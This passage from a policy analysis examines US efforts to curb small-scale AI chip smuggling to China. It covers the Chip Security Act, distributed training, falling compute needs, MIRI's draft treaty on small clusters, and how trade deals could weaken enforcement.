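By 4 December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the Chip Security Act in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to add the act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval shortly before Huang's hearing. Congress still had to publish and pass the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

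Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would find the defence bill hard to veto because it contains military spending he wants. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill. That act would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips.

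The agreed package contains two other measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress more say over changes to the rules. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Neither would do much about small illegal sales, since a ban on granting licences doesn't affect dealers who never apply for them.

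The Chip Security Act could tighten enforcement on small transactions considerably, depending on how the Commerce Department carries it out. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. Infobae reports that the text accepts site inspections and sworn company statements as well as signals from the chips. If Commerce requires signals from every advanced chip, checking a single card in Kuala Lumpur will be as easy as checking a warehouse full of them. If it accepts sworn statements instead, small buyers will only have to sign another form, and shell companies will lie on it.

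Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion. This could bring in tips about small sales, for instance when someone in China requests a repair under a Thai company's warranty. So the sign of tighter enforcement would be Commerce Department regulations that cover each chip and include older chips and resellers, not the vote on the bill.

### When a few chips become more dangerous

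Small purchases would be a bigger security problem if buyers could combine the chips into something dangerous, or if each chip could be used to do more harm on its own.

Developers normally train a large model on chips in one place because the chips need very fast connections to combine their corrections to the model after every step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before averaging its changes with the other sites. This cut communication about 500-fold in their experiments, which makes ordinary internet connections usable.

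Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 servers across three continents. At eight H100s per server, that is 112 chips. The run lasted 42 days and used at most 113,000 chip-hours, less than 0.4% of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The chips spent about 83% of their time on useful work, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States.

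Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of the leading developers' runs. The internet runs' computing power was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leaders. If both trends continued, which is far from certain, the internet runs would catch up in about five years.

Training across scattered servers probably matters less for chips that reach China than for chips that stay outside it. Someone who buys 100 smuggled servers in Shenzhen can put them all in one building, because Chinese law does not forbid it. A Chinese developer who controls 100 single servers in ten other countries can't easily do that, so would gain more from training across them. The November rule's clause on linked data centres covers part of this problem, but only if BIS knows that one customer controls all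 the servers.

Falling computing needs affect chips everywhere. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s for three months today. If nothing but the training methods changed, the same result would later take this many H100s for three months:

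| Time from now | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3,600 | 12,500 | 30,000 |
| 4 years | 130 | 1,600 | 9,300 |
| 6 years | 5 | 200 | 2,800 |

The lowest figures are unrealistic, since five chips could not hold a very large model in memory, and past progress may not continue. But at the middle rate, a group of small buyers could assemble enough chips within about six years. Two hundred H100s fill 25 standard servers, and a typical Shenzhen vendor in the 2023 and 2024 news reports sold that many chips in a year.

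DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1, shows how few chips a good model can need. DeepSeek reported training it in about 2.8 million H800 hours, less than a tenth of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1. If the computing needed had halved every eight months since V3 came out in December 2024, training a model of that standard would now take about 160 chips, or 20 servers, for three months. The model would, however, be two years out of date.

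Whether dispersed purchases matter therefore depends on which models officials fear. A smuggling network would still need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to match the leading developers, which means thousands of single-server purchases. But a few hundred chips may soon be enough to produce the kind of model that was alarming a few years ago.

Running a model could raise the danger sooner than training one. If a developer released the weights of a model that was very good at hacking, or if somebody stole them, a buyer could run it on one server without training anything. Smuggled single servers would then deserve more attention as soon as the weights spread. The clearest signs that enforcement might tighten would be an official assessment that a few chips can run a seriously dangerous model, or a cut in the limit of 12 million TPP on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

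### A treaty that counts small clusters

Some researchers want an international agreement that would make small clusters a central concern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a draft in November 2025. It would require governments to find clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $480,000 at $30,000 a chip, and move them to declared sites for monitoring. An undeclared building could hold two standard servers but not three.

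MIRI chose a low limit because the draft would also ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so they would take two years to reach that total at full speed, and about five years at a more realistic 40%. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested an even lower limit in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, of eight of the best chips of 2024, or one server.

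The November 2026 rule sets its limit for Chinese customers of a foreign data centre at about 758 H100s, roughly 47 times the limit in MIRI's draft. A government enforcing MIRI's limit could not concentrate on big shipments, because someone could hide a banned cluster by buying one server from each of three shops.

A treaty of this kind would also change who enforces the rules. Chinese police have no reason to stop a Shenzhen vendor from selling smuggled H100s today, but they would if China had promised to register the chips. Finding the chips already in China would be a huge task. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for more than 41,000 clusters of 16.

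No government appears to have endorsed the draft, which would require both the United States and China to accept intrusive checks on ordinary companies and universities. Adopting it would be the strongest trigger for policing small deals, but it is probably the least likely one in the next few years. An early sign would be the two countries agreeing in talks to exchange counts of their chips.

### Money and instructions from Congress

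A bigger budget would let BIS check more small buyers, but BIS might not spend it that way. The agents that the administration has asked Congress to fund could work on large cases instead. The defence bill could also give BIS more work without more staff, because the bill sets policy and separate spending bills fund the bureau.

Instructions from Congress could matter more than the total. Lawmakers could tell BIS to reserve a fixed share of its end-use checks for randomly chosen small buyers, or to publish figures on its checks, seizures and warning letters, broken down by number of chips. Publishing these figures would cost little and show for the first time whether officials look at sales of one or two servers. Neither idea appears in the descriptions of the three measures that Congress plans to attach to the defence bill.

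Congress could also clarify whether BIS may restrict renting. Nvidia now says it supports writing that authority into law, which the Remote Access Security Act would do, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Without such a law, BIS might have to defend the November rule in court, using time it could spend on inspections.

### What would push the other way

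A trade deal could weaken enforcement quickly. The next sign will come in January 2027. If BIS extends its suspension of the Affiliates Rule again then, that would suggest the administration still puts trade first. The administration could also agree to keep Chinese firms off the Entity List, as it seems to have done in practice for more than a year. The AI Overwatch Act would make such bargains harder by letting Congress review decisions to loosen the chip rules.

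A deal would probably affect small smugglers less than large companies, because diplomats bargain over licences for Alibaba or restrictions on a major supplier, not over a dealer with two servers. But if Washington allowed sales of better chips to China, small cases involving those chips could become harder to prosecute, for the same reason as the Gatekeeper case.

Better Chinese chips would weaken the case for the controls as a whole. Huawei's Ascend 910C already has roughly four-fifths of an H100's processing performance, though Chinese factories have struggled to make enough advanced chips. If a Chinese company could buy a local chip as good as the American one at a normal price, it would have no reason to pay a smuggler twice the American price, and BIS would gain little by catching smugglers.

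Large buyers would probably switch to Huawei's chips first, because a company with 20,000 chips can pay engineers to rewrite its software, while a laboratory with two would rather keep using programs written for Nvidia's. Small purchases could therefore continue after the bulk trade had shrunk, when officials would have less reason to care about them. A fall in the price of smuggled chips in Shenzhen would be an early sign. If an H200 there dropped from the $60,000 that Northwestern Polytechnical paid in October 2026 to near its American price, either Chinese buyers would have found enough chips elsewhere or smuggling would have become much more effective.
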